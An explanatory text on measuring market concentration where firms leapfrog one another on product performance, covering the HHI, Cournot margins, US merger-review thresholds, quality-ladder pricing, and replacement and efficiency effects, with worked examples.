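# Measuring market concentration where firms compete by overtaking one another on performance

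## Market shares, concentration indices and market power

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Economists and competition authorities, the agencies that enforce antitrust law, compute it from market shares, usually as a single number, and treat it as a first sign of whether firms face enough rivalry to hold prices down. This approach suits industries like steel or cement, where firms sell much the same thing year after year. The number is harder to interpret in industries where firms compete to bring out better products than those already on sale.

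Suppose a market has two firms. One makes 80% of the sales this year, and the other makes 80% next year after releasing something better. The market looks concentrated in either year alone, and the usual indices are the same in both years because they don't depend on which firm holds which share. Over the two years combined, however, the firms have equal shares. A market in which the same firm held 80% in both years would look identical to this one in any single year, although its buyers may be a good deal worse off.

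### Shares and indices

A firm's market share is its sales divided by the sales of all firms in the relevant market, which is the set of products and places within which buyers can readily switch. Drawing that boundary takes judgement. The usual test is whether a single firm that owned every product inside the proposed boundary could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, commonly 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to another product, the boundary is too narrow and should include that product.

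A firm's market share can depend on whether it is measured by revenue, units or users, and over what period. The economists Katz and Shelanski, in *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets*, distinguish a firm's share of the installed base (everything buyers already own) from its share of sales to new customers. The first reflects past sales and the second current sales, but neither may indicate the firm's future position. Suppose the two firms in the opening case sell a durable product and total sales are the same each year. At the end of the second year, the new leader has 80% of current sales but 50% of the products in use.

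The simplest index is the four-firm ratio, which adds up the four largest shares. It is crude because it ignores how those shares are split among the four firms. A market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% scores 100%, and so does a market in which one firm has 97% and three others have 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), named after the economists Orris Herfindahl and Albert Hirschman, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the lopsided one has an HHI of 9,412. The index approaches 0 when a market has very many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when it has only one firm.

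With shares written as fractions, the index of 3,000 becomes 0.30, which is the chance that two dollars of sales picked at random went to the same firm. Its reciprocal, 1/0.30 or about 3.3, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. The market has four firms, but because their shares are unequal, it is as concentrated as a market with 3.3 equal firms. The two-firm market from the opening case has an HHI of 6,800 in each year, equivalent to about 1.5 equal firms, and an HHI of 5,000 over the two years together.

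All of these measures depend on how the market is defined. Suppose buyers of the four firms' product would also readily switch to a neighbouring product, which ten small firms sell in equal amounts, and that those ten together sell as much as the first four. Including the second product in the market halves each of the original shares and lowers the HHI from 3,000 to 1,000, even though only the market definition has changed.

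### Why the index might measure market power

None of this arithmetic involves a price, whereas market power is the ability to keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level for a sustained period. Economists often gauge the price side with the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by price. A firm that charges $100 for a product whose next unit costs $80 to make has a Lerner index of 0.20. In textbook perfect competition, price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero.

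The best explanation of why a sum of squared shares would be related to market power comes from a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, several firms sell an identical good. Each chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total output.

Write qᵢ for firm i's quantity, Q for the total, P(Q) for the price and cᵢ for the firm's marginal cost. An extra unit brings the firm the price P, but it also pushes the price down slightly on everything else the firm sells. At the firm's best quantity, what it gains from the extra unit just equals what the unit costs to make:

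P + P′(Q) · qᵢ = cᵢ

P′(Q) is the slope of the demand curve, a negative number. Moving terms across and dividing by price gives the firm's Lerner index, Lᵢ:

Lᵢ = (P − cᵢ) / P = −P′(Q) · qᵢ / P

Now multiply and divide the right-hand side by Q:

Lᵢ = [−P′(Q) · Q / P] · (qᵢ / Q)

The last factor is the firm's market share, sᵢ. The factor in square brackets is 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. So Lᵢ = sᵢ / ε, and a firm with twice the share has twice the margin. To get an average for the whole market, weight each firm's margin by its share and add up:

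Σ sᵢLᵢ = Σ sᵢ² / ε = HHI / ε

Each share sᵢ is squared because it enters the average margin twice. Bigger firms have bigger margins, and they also get more weight in the average.

With a demand elasticity of 2, the firms with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% have margins of 20, 15, 10 and 5%. Their share-weighted average margin is the HHI of 0.30 divided by 2, or 15%. With an elasticity of 1, the same shares would give an average margin of 30%. Even within the model, we therefore can't calculate margins from the HHI without knowing the elasticity.

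A more serious problem is that the formula links two results of the same process, so it is easy to misread as a claim that concentration *causes* high prices. Suppose that demand in the example is P = 150 − Q and the four firms have marginal costs of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The price is then 100, the quantities are 20, 15, 10 and 5, and the elasticity is 2, as above. The largest firm is the largest because it has the lowest marginal cost. Now consider two changes separately. In the first, the two smallest firms merge and produce all their output at the lower of their two costs. In the second, no firms merge, and the leader cuts its marginal cost from 80 to 70.

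| | HHI | Price | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 100 | 15% |
| The two smallest firms merge | 3,544 | 101.25 | 17% |
| The leader cuts its cost to 70 | 3,794 | 98 | 20% |

The merger and the cost cut both raise the HHI and the average margin, but buyers pay more after the merger and less after the cost cut. Because the cost cut raises the HHI further, someone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that it was the worse outcome for buyers. This happens even in Cournot's own model, which has no new products.

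Concentration can also be a poor guide to market power for simpler reasons. A market of many small brands can have a low HHI even though each brand charges its loyal buyers well over cost. With only two sellers, the HHI can be high even though the threat that a third firm could start selling within weeks keeps both from raising their prices. Katz and Shelanski argue that, even where there is little innovation, nobody should use shares to predict market power without an empirically supported theory that shares are informative about competition. Cournot's model provides a theory linking shares to market power, but testing whether it fits a given industry requires data on that industry.

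### The thresholds in US merger review

Competition authorities still use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for a fairly modest purpose, which is to decide which mergers deserve suspicion. In the US, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers under the Merger Guidelines they issued together in 2023. *Guideline 1* classes a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30%. The firms can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds.

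The presumption is strict. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, which is above the threshold, and a market of six has an HHI of 1,667, which is below it. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab, so a firm with 10% that buys one with 5% adds exactly 100 points. In the four-firm example, a merger of the two smallest firms would add 400 points and any other merger would add more, so the presumption would apply to every merger in that market.

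The 2ab rule assumes that the merged firm keeps all the buyers of both firms. In the worked example, the merged firm would cut its output and end up with 23% of sales instead of 30%, so the model gives an HHI of 3,544 after the merger, while the agencies' sum would give 3,400. This difference hardly matters for a first screen. The thresholds also do not vary with the elasticity of demand, although under Cournot's formula an HHI of 1,800 implies an average margin of 9% at an elasticity of 2 and 18% at an elasticity of 1.

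The HHI thresholds in the US merger guidelines have changed over time. The 1982 guidelines, the first to mention the HHI, set 1,800 as the mark of a highly concentrated market and 100 points as a significant increase. The agencies kept both thresholds until 2010, when they raised them to 2,500 and 200. They returned to the original pair in 2023 on the ground that it better reflected the law and the risks. The stated purpose of the guidelines changed too. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which does research for the US Congress, points out that the guidelines of 1982, 1984 and 1992 emphasised market power and its exercise, whereas the draft of July 2023 emphasised harm to "competition" more generally.

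The 2023 thresholds very probably still apply in December 2026. After the change of administration, Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, a memorandum he wrote as chairman of the FTC, told staff that the 2023 guidelines were in effect and would remain their framework until the agencies adopted any revisions. The Department of Justice announced the same thing that day, according to the law firm Dechert. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the guidelines as current when it sets out the conditions under which a failing company may sell itself to a competitor. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that the handling of cases has changed, with more negotiated settlements and faster reviews. Because neither agency's announcement is recent, the evidence that the thresholds still apply comes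 from practice and is a little indirect.

### What fails when firms compete on performance

Cournot's result requires a fixed product that is identical across firms, a fixed technology, firms that choose quantities, and a single period. All of these assumptions are less realistic when firms compete on performance, though some are affected more than others.

The first assumption to fail is that all firms sell an identical product. When they do, there is one price, and a firm's share is just its share of the quantity sold. When some products are better than others, there are several prices, and a large share may come from a lead in quality, a low price or both. The derivation does not cover the case where most buyers simply pick whichever product is best for the money, in which even a small lead may be enough for a large share.

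Technology is not fixed either, because these firms compete by changing it. This makes the Lerner index less reliable, as well as the HHI. Evans and Schmalensee (2002), in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries*, describe industries where firms spend heavily to develop a product and very little to make another copy. They report that in 1998 materials took 52% of revenue in US manufacturing as a whole and 19% in software. Materials are only a rough proxy for marginal cost, but if they were the whole of it, the Lerner index would be 0.48 for the average manufacturer and 0.81 for the average software firm. Part of that gap may be market power, but part surely covers programmers' pay, which a firm that priced at marginal cost would never recover. Katz and Shelanski make a similar point about profits, which may only be the return on earlier, risky research.

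Quantity-setting is a slightly better assumption, because it fits firms that must build capacity long before they sell anything, and firms that compete on performance can still run short of capacity. But where an extra copy costs almost nothing, a seller sets a price and serves every buyer willing to pay it, which changes the result. If two firms with equal costs sell an identical good and compete by setting prices, each gains by undercutting the other until price falls to marginal cost. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this objection to Cournot in 1883. The average margin in such a market is zero, even though the HHI is 5,000.

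The remaining assumption, that firms compete in a single period, is probably the one that matters most for the two firms that trade places. Cournot's model has no earlier or later periods. Katz and Shelanski describe firms that compete one after another for the whole market, so that one dominates sales at any moment while the rest work on the product that might displace it. Evans and Schmalensee, who want antitrust authorities to take more account of such contests, accept that most leading firms in these industries have considerable market power in the short run. So the firm with 80% this year may well be charging far more than its marginal cost, and its buyers may have no equally good alternative. But market power in the full sense must last "for a sustained period", and one year's shares and margins contain no information about how long the firm's lead will last.

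## How shares and prices form when firms compete on performance

The two firms that take turns holding 80% of sales are leapfrogging, meaning the firm behind passes the leader by releasing a better product. In price competition, firms win buyers by charging less for products that stay the same. A firm that leapfrogs may take the old leader's sales even while charging more than the old leader did.

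Leapfrogging also differs from competition through variety. A new flavour of ice cream attracts the people who like it, and everyone else keeps buying what they bought before. Economists call this horizontal differentiation, because buyers would disagree about which product is best even at equal prices. Leapfrogging involves vertical differentiation, where all buyers would choose the same product at equal prices, so the worse one has to be cheaper to sell at all. Firms seem to put most of their research into making products better in this sense. In *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) cite an old survey in which firms devoted 59% of their research spending to improving products, 28% to new products and 13% to new processes. They add that many "new" products replace old ones that did a similar job, so the 59% figure may be too low.

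In many models of research, firms compete once for a patent and the winner keeps the market for good. In *Antitrust in Innovative Industries*, Segal and Whinston instead model a market in which a patent protects the winner's product forever, but the loser can still take over by inventing something better. Word processing on personal computers followed this pattern. According to Evans and Schmalensee, WordPerfect displaced the early leader, WordStar, and led for about six years until Microsoft Word displaced it.

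### Competition for the market

Economists speak of competition for the market when the winner of a contest takes most sales until the next contest. In ordinary competition *in* the market, several firms sell side by side and compete on price and output. The best-known statement of the first idea is in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1950; first published in 1942), although the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter did not use the term. He argues that the competition that counts comes from new products, new technologies and new ways of organising a business. It threatens existing firms' "foundations and their very lives", not just the margins of their profits. His example is the local shop, which is threatened less by similar shops than by department stores and supermarkets.

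Schumpeter drew two conclusions that matter for measurement. He wanted to judge such a process over decades or centuries, and thought it pointless to judge it at a single date. He also thought that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks." He claimed that in many cases, though not all, a firm alone in its field would feel threatened enough to behave, in the long run, much as it would under perfect competition. The chapter has no model of how the threat would lower a price.

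### One round on the quality ladder

The quality-ladder model offers a theory of prices in markets where firms repeatedly overtake one another. In Grossman and Helpman's version, each product has a ladder of possible qualities, and a research success puts one firm one step above the current best. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt developed a similar model at about the same time, in which one success improves every product in the economy at once. Both are models of economic growth, but we can use them to look at the price in one market in one round.

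Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 1, and each buyer wants one unit. All buyers agree that the leader's product is worth 10 to them and the follower's 9. The follower will go as low as 1 to make a sale, and at that price its product would leave a buyer with a gain of 9 − 1 = 8. The leader must leave buyers at least as well off, so it can charge 10 − 8 = 2. At that price, or a hair below it, the leader sells to everyone. In general:

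leader's price = unit cost + quality gap

In *Quality Competition in a Winner-Take-All Market*, Riordan (2006) also uses a model in which buyers are alike and the better product takes the whole market.

Now suppose the leader's product is worth 14 and the follower's is still worth 9. The gap is 5, so the leader charges 6 and makes 5 on each unit instead of 1. Its Lerner index rises from 0.50 to 0.83 because its market power depends on the size of its lead. The HHI stays at 10,000 because the leader sells to everyone as long as it is ahead, however small the lead.

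The size of the gap is hard to predict, even for someone who knows both firms' costs and starting positions. In Riordan's model, firms decide how much to spend on quality before they set prices, and one starting position can lead to many outcomes. In one case where a firm begins with a small advantage, there are eleven equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own). An observer would therefore have to look at the products themselves, or at their prices, to find the gap.

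Grossman and Helpman's pricing rule is slightly different, because in their model one unit of a better product replaces more than one unit of the old one. If each step raises quality by 25%, one new unit replaces 1.25 old ones, so the leader can charge 1.25 times its unit cost, and the Lerner index is 0.20. Cournot's formula, which divides the HHI by the elasticity of demand, fails here. Buyers in the model spend a fixed sum on each product, so the elasticity is 1, and a single seller has an HHI of 1 when shares are fractions. The formula therefore gives a margin of 100% of the price, which is impossible at any finite price if the product costs something to make. The formula leaves out the old product, which the follower would still sell at cost.

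How much buyers gain from the next improvement depends on which firm makes it. In the earlier example, the two firms' products are worth 10 and 9. If the follower releases a product worth 11, the best alternative is the old leader's product, worth 10 and offered at cost. The new leader charges 2, and buyers keep a gain of 9 instead of 8. If the leader releases the new product instead, the best alternative is still worth only 9, so the price rises to 3 and buyers still keep 8.

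A rival that matched the leader would help buyers just as much as one that moved ahead to 11. If both products were worth 10, Bertrand's undercutting would bring the price down to 1 and leave buyers with a gain of 9. But Grossman and Helpman point out that the imitator would then earn no profit to recover its research costs, so in their model nobody imitates.

None of these prices depends on how soon a rival will overtake the leader. A leader with ten years left at the top and a leader with ten days left would both charge 2. This is awkward for Schumpeter's claim about discipline, because in the model the threat shortens the time the leader earns its margin but doesn't reduce the margin. Evans and Schmalensee offer a reason why real leaders may keep prices down. An entrant is more attractive to buyers when the leader's price is high and its network of users is small, so a high price now can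 make later entry easier. This is plausible for products such as operating systems, which are worth more to each user when many others use them, but less so for products whose users gain nothing from one another.

### When the old product stops limiting the price

The leader's price rises with the performance gap only up to the monopoly price, which is what a firm with no rivals would charge. Beyond that, a higher price would lose the leader too many sales. A drastic innovation is so much better than the old product that its owner can ignore that product and charge the monopoly price.

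To find the dividing line, suppose that buyers' valuations of the new product range evenly from 0 to 10, and that each buyer values the old product at g less. Unit cost is still 1. A seller without rivals would charge 5.50, halfway between its cost and the highest valuation. With the old product on sale at cost, however, nobody will pay more than 1 + g for the new one, so the leader charges 5.50 or 1 + g, whichever is lower. It charges 2 with a gap of 1, 4 with a gap of 3, and 5.50 with any gap of 4.5 or more, while the HHI is 10,000 in every case.

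So a leader can take every sale with an innovation that is far from drastic. Evans and Schmalensee use "drastic" more loosely, for innovations that destroy the market for an older product, as the pocket calculator did to the slide rule. This looser sense is about sales, and the calculator's eventual share of sales doesn't show whether the slide rule held down the price of early calculators while people could still choose it.

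Schumpeter wrote that a new product doesn't confer monopoly by itself, because it has to compete with the old ones (reprinted in McCraw 2012, *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition*). He thought that even a patent usually doesn't change this, though it may where the new product is spectacularly superior.

In Grossman and Helpman's model, no improvement is drastic, because the old product always limits the price of the new one. Buyers spend a fixed sum, so a seller without rivals would keep raising its price without limit.

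A leader that also owns the old product can withdraw it, so that it no longer holds down the price of the new one. Durable products are an exception, because buyers who already have the old version can keep using it for free. If they value the old version at 9 and the new one at 10, they will pay at most 1 for the new one, which only covers its cost. Even a software firm with no rivals may have this problem whenever it sells an upgrade.

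### Buyers who disagree

In these examples one firm makes every sale, which is rare in practice. The result depends on buyers agreeing exactly about how much better the leader's product is. Riordan contrasts his model with others in which buyers differ in how much they care about quality, including one that Avner Shaked and John Sutton published in 1982.

A small example of this kind has both firms making sales. Everyone values the older product at 9 and agrees that the newer one is better, but the extra value ranges evenly from 0 to 2, with an average of 1. Unit costs are 1, as before. Buyers who care a lot about quality go to the leader, and the others take the cheaper product. If p₁ is the leader's price and p₂ the follower's, each firm's best price given the other's is:

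p₁ = (3 + p₂) / 2

p₂ = (1 + p₁) / 2

Both equations hold when the leader charges 2.33 and the follower 1.67, and the leader makes two thirds of the sales. If the extra value ranges from 0 to 10 instead, with an average of 5, both firms charge much more but their shares stay the same.

| Buyers | Average quality gap | HHI | Leader's price | Follower's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the gap | 1 | 10,000 | 2.00 | no sales |
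| Agree on the gap | 5 | 10,000 | 6.00 | no sales |
| Differ | 1 | 5,556 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Differ | 5 | 5,556 | 7.67 | 4.33 |

The HHI is again the same for a small gap and a large one, but the leader's price is higher in the less concentrated market. When some buyers care little about quality, the follower can make sales without cutting its price to cost, so the leader can charge more too. With an average gap of 1, buyers keep an average gain of 7.78, slightly less than the 8 they kept when they all agreed, even though the HHI has fallen by almost half.

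Buyers may also disagree for reasons unrelated to quality, such as habit or the look of a product. The logit model, a standard tool for estimating demand, allows for this by adding a random personal taste to each buyer's valuation of each product. If the products have qualities v₁ and v₂ and every buyer chooses one of them, the leader's share is:

s₁ = e^(v₁ − p₁) / [e^(v₁ − p₁) + e^(v₂ − p₂)]

The units depend on how much tastes vary, so a gap of 1 is a large lead where tastes are similar and a small one where they vary widely. In this model, the leader's share grows with its lead when prices are equal. A gap of one unit gives the leader e / (e + 1), or about 73% of sales, and the follower 27%, for an HHI near 6,070. A gap of two units gives 88% and 12%, for an HHI of about 7,900.

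But a leader would usually charge more for the better product. If both firms have unit costs of 1 and each sets the price that maximizes its profit, a leader that is one unit ahead charges about 3.39 and its rival about 2.72. The leader's share is only 58%, and the HHI is about 5,130, barely above the 5,000 for two identical firms. The leader gives up some sales for a bigger margin, so the HHI understates its lead.

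The market for anti-ulcer drugs was closer to these examples than to the all-or-nothing case. In Evans and Schmalensee's account, Tagamet came out in 1977, and Zantac entered in 1983 and had overtaken it by 1988. In 1993, ten years after Zantac entered, Zantac had 55% of the market, Tagamet still had 21%, and two later drugs had 15% and 9%, which makes an HHI of 3,772. Tagamet may have kept its share because some doctors thought it was the better drug or because it was cheaper, and the shares are consistent with either explanation.

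### Shares by the month and by the year

When the lead changes often, the HHI can vary greatly with the period over which sales are measured. Suppose again that buyers agree about quality, two firms alternate as leader every month, and total sales are the same each month. In any month one firm sells everything, so the HHI is 10,000. Over the year each firm has half of sales, so the HHI is 5,000. If four firms rotate, the yearly HHI is 2,500. If six rotate, it is 1,667, which is below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though one firm makes all the sales in every month.

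The monthly and yearly figures have an exact relationship. With equal sales each month and shares as fractions:

yearly HHI = average monthly HHI − Σ Var(sᵢ)

Var(sᵢ) is the variance of firm i's monthly share over the year. With two alternating firms, each share switches between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 0.25, so the yearly HHI is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Because a variance can't be negative, the yearly index is never higher than the monthly average, and the two are equal only if no firm's share changes.

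The yearly figure therefore mixes how concentrated sales are at any moment with how much they shift between firms during the year. Two firms that each sold half the output in every month would also have a yearly HHI of 5,000. Two firms that each led for six months would have the same figure, with one change of leader instead of eleven, so any measure of turnover has to use the monthly shares.

The monthly HHI measures concentration among the firms selling at the time someone buys, while the yearly HHI measures how sales, and the revenue they provide for further research, are divided among the firms that take the lead. Which period is more useful for buyers depends on how often they choose. Someone who can switch every month has the best product all year, whereas someone who signs a one-year contract in January has January's best product until the contract ends. If all buyers signed one-year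 contracts in January, that month's leader would make the whole year's sales and the yearly HHI would be 10,000, however often other firms took the technical lead.

Averaging market shares over a longer window doesn't lower the price buyers paid. If each new leader is one unit ahead of the last, buyers pay 2 every month, whether two firms or six take turns leading. With six firms and an elasticity of 2, applying Cournot's formula to the yearly HHI gives an average margin of 8%, but the true margin is 50%.

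Still, the yearly HHI can reflect a difference that matters to buyers. Suppose the best product is worth 10 in January and improves by one unit a month, reaching 21 in December. If two firms take turns making the improvements, the second-best product in December is worth 20, the price is still 2 and buyers keep a gain of 19. If one firm makes every improvement while its rival stays at 9, the price rises to 13 and buyers keep only 8, the same as in January. The monthly HHI is 10,000 in both cases, but the yearly HHI is 5,000 in the first and 10,000 in the second.

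The yearly figure is reliable here only because the second firm's rival does not improve. If the rival improved every month but always stayed one unit behind, the same firm would lead all year and the yearly HHI would again be 10,000. The price in December would be 2, and buyers would keep 19, just as they do when the firms take turns leading.

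## When a leader is overtaken and when it pulls ahead

Whether a leader's price keeps climbing depends on whether its rivals keep improving. A firm with 80% of sales is therefore less of a worry if another firm is likely to pass it soon. The contestability of a lead is the likelihood that a rival or entrant will take it within a stated time. It depends partly on what rivals can do, such as whether they can learn from the leader's work. It also depends on how much each firm would gain by winning, because the firm with the most to gain will usually spend the most.

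### What each firm would gain

Suppose an incumbent, the firm that already sells the best product, earns 10 a year. If it brings out a new product, it will earn 12. If an entrant brings out the new product first, the entrant will earn 5 and the incumbent, with only the old product to sell, will earn 3.

If no entrant threatens the incumbent, it gains only 2 by innovating, because 10 of the 12 it would earn replaces profits it already has. An entrant has no existing profits to replace, so it would gain 5, even though it would have to compete with the old product. The incumbent's weaker incentive to innovate is called the replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. If developing the new product cost the equivalent of 4 a year, the entrant would develop it and the unthreatened incumbent would not.

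The calculation changes once the incumbent believes that the entrant will launch the product if it doesn't. Keeping the 10 is no longer possible. The incumbent will earn 12 if it wins and 3 if it loses, so winning is worth 9 to the incumbent and still only 5 to the entrant. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that if the two firms were bidding for a patent on the new product, the incumbent would therefore win. The reason is the efficiency effect, an incumbent's stronger incentive to win a race because monopoly profit exceeds the combined profits of two rivals:

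incumbent's gain − entrant's gain = (12 − 3) − 5 = 12 − (3 + 5) = 4

The incumbent's current profit of 10 does not appear in this sum, because the incumbent stops earning it whichever firm wins.

An incumbent might even buy the patent and never use it. It would keep earning 10 instead of 3, so the patent would be worth 7 to it, still more than the entrant would pay. The leader would keep its share without improving anything. This only works if the patent covers the only practical route to a better product, since an incumbent can't buy every idea that might displace it.

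### When success is uncertain

An auction has a winner, but a year of research may produce nothing. Suppose instead that each firm spends money to raise its chance of success this year, and that the incumbent keeps its 10 if both fail. What the incumbent gains from a success now depends on what would have happened without it. If the entrant would have won, the incumbent gains 9. If nobody would have won, it gains 2. Write θ for the chance that the entrant would have won:

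incumbent's gain from success = 9θ + 2(1 − θ) = 2 + 7θ

The entrant gains 5 in either case, because it earns nothing without the new product. The incumbent therefore has the stronger incentive only if θ is above 3/7, or about 43%. Below that, the replacement effect outweighs the efficiency effect.

Now suppose the innovation is drastic, so that an entrant with the new product would earn the full monopoly profit of 12 and the incumbent would earn nothing. Monopoly profit no longer exceeds what the two firms would earn together, so the efficiency effect disappears. The incumbent gains 12θ + 2(1 − θ), or 2 + 10θ, while the entrant gains 12.

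| Chance that the entrant would otherwise win | Ordinary innovation: incumbent's gain | Ordinary innovation: entrant's gain | Drastic innovation: incumbent's gain | Drastic innovation: entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 100% | 9 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

An incumbent gains as much as an entrant from winning a drastic innovation only if the entrant is certain to win when the incumbent does not. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can therefore reverse Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion. In her model, success comes at a random date, and when the innovation is drastic the incumbent spends less on research than its challenger and is more likely to lose its place. The incumbent starts with all the sales in every row of the table, so its market share does not indicate which firm will spend more.

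Adding challengers makes it more likely that one will succeed, but it may also make each one try less hard. Katz and Shelanski point out that a firm in a crowded race may think its chance of winning is too small to justify as much research.

### Races that repeat

Winning one race often gives a firm a head start in the next. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole asked in 1983 when a small head start decides a race in advance. Suppose a new product takes ten steps of research, the leader is one step ahead, and each firm can see the other's progress. Whenever the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first. The follower would pay for research that never earns anything, so it drops out, and the leader can then slow down.

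This kind of pre-emption fails if the follower can overtake the leader before the leader reacts, for example by working in secret or making a breakthrough that skips several steps. Both firms then have a reason to keep going, so the possibility of being overtaken can keep a leader working hard even in years when it stays ahead.

John Vickers showed in 1986 that the outcome also depends on how fiercely firms compete between innovations. In his model, firms compete for a series of cheaper production processes, which have much the same effect as better products because they let a firm offer buyers more for their money. For example, suppose demand is P = 20 − Q, the leader's unit cost is 4 and the follower's is 5. A new process will cut the unit cost to 3 for whichever firm gets it.

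If the firms set prices, the one with the lower cost charges just under its rival's cost and makes every sale. A leader with the new process would charge 5, sell 15 units and earn 2 on each, or 30 in total. If they set quantities, as in Cournot's model, both make sales and earn a profit.

| | Profits if the leader gets the process | Profits if the follower gets it | Worth of winning to the leader | Worth of winning to the follower |
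|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms set prices | Leader 30, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Firms set quantities | Leader 40, follower 19 | Leader 25, follower 36 | 15 | 17 |

When firms compete by setting prices, the leader will outbid the follower for the new process, and its cost advantage grows from 1 to 2. Under this Bertrand competition, two firms with similar costs would undercut each other and earn very little, so the leader will pay a lot to avoid that. When firms compete by setting quantities, the follower will outbid the leader and take the lead, because both firms earn a decent profit even when their costs are close, and the new process cuts the follower's cost by 2 but the leader's by only 1.

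The bids here count only the profits until the next process arrives. Vickers let firms look further ahead and also found lasting dominance under fierce price competition and alternating leaders under softer competition. A long lead can be better for buyers than a short one, at least at first. At the starting costs of 4 and 5, buyers pay 5 in the market where the leader will last and 9.67 in the market where the firms will take turns. Buyers in the first market may lose out later, because the price stays at 5 for as long as the follower's cost does, however far the leader's cost falls.

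In 1993 Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and Vickers studied a more general contest, in which two firms continually spend money to shift their relative positions. They found that the firms tend to move towards positions where their combined profits are larger. If two close rivals earn less in total than a dominant firm and a weak one, the gap tends to widen, though research costs and other effects can work against this tendency.

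According to Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, game-theoretic models give little guidance on whether a leader will try harder or less hard than its rival when that rival draws closer. In some of them, the leader may even find it best to stop research, although this makes it easier for a rival to leapfrog it.

### Advantages that build up and knowledge that leaks out

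In these examples, either firm could make the next improvement. In practice, leading may make a firm better at improving its product, for example by giving it more experience. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011), a study of the two main makers of processors for personal computers, explains that as a firm gains practice with a design, it gets more usable chips from each silicon wafer, its unit cost falls and its processors get faster. A firm that has sold more chips will usually have had more practice, although it must lose some of the benefit when it moves to a new design.

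Data from users could have a similar effect. A firm with many users can see what they do and where the product fails them, use this to improve the product, and attract more users. The leader's advantage would depend on how much the leader still learned from each additional user, and would be small if a rival with a tenth of the users learned nearly as much.

Network effects, where a product is worth more to each user when others use it, also favour the leader. Evans and Schmalensee argue that a small firm can't overtake the leader of such a market with slightly better versions of its product and needs a major innovation. Network effects therefore protect the leader from small improvements but not from drastic innovations, which challengers have a stronger incentive than the leader to pursue in Reinganum's model.

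Learning can also help the challenger. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, models an entrant that chooses when to enter a market where firms learn from their own use of a technology. By entering early or waiting, the entrant can sometimes delay or prevent the incumbent's switch to the new technology. If the incumbent never switches, its experience with the old technology is of limited use.

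A leader may also protect itself by making entry harder rather than improving its product. Katz and Shelanski cite the US government's argument, in its case against Microsoft, that the company had tried to thwart a challenge from Netscape, a maker of web browsers. A long lead in such a market might reflect exclusion as much as better research.

Imitation and spillovers (benefits to one firm from another's research) weaken the leader's position. The processor makers Intel and AMD license much of their technology to each other, and Goettler and Gordon say that this keeps either from getting too far ahead. But if rivals can copy an improvement quickly, the firm that paid for it earns less from it. Spillovers therefore help a follower catch up but also give the leader less reason to move further ahead, and which effect matters more in a given industry is an empirical question.

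### How old products affected leaders in disk drives and processors

Hard disk drives are useful for studying the replacement effect because each generation differed from the last in disk diameter, which is easy to measure. The diameter shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, used trade reports to follow 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Only about half of the incumbents made the next generation of drive, and those that did started about two years after the entrants. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank.

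A firm counted as an entrant only when it shipped a drive of the new generation, so all entrants adopted the new technology by definition. This makes the finding about half of incumbents weaker evidence than the two-year delay, which compares only firms that made the change.

Incumbents may have been late because they didn't want to lose sales of their old drives, or because they were slow or inefficient organisations. To separate these causes, Igami studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and how a firm's profits depended on the number of firms making each. He then worked out what adoption costs would best explain when firms began making 3.5-inch drives. With these estimates, he could simulate how the industry would have developed if incumbents had ignored the effect of new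 drives on sales of their old ones.

In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants to the replacement effect. The incumbents lagged even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt entrants and a substantial cost advantage over them, which counts against the idea that they were bad at research. The motive to pre-empt probably didn't outweigh the replacement effect partly because there were so many manufacturers. In the example with profits of 10 and 12, the incumbent keeps the entrant out by launching first, but a disk-drive maker that moved early would still have faced other firms with the same product.

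The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than the 57% figure, which comes from comparing simulations. The 2013 draft also assumes that firms correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would change.

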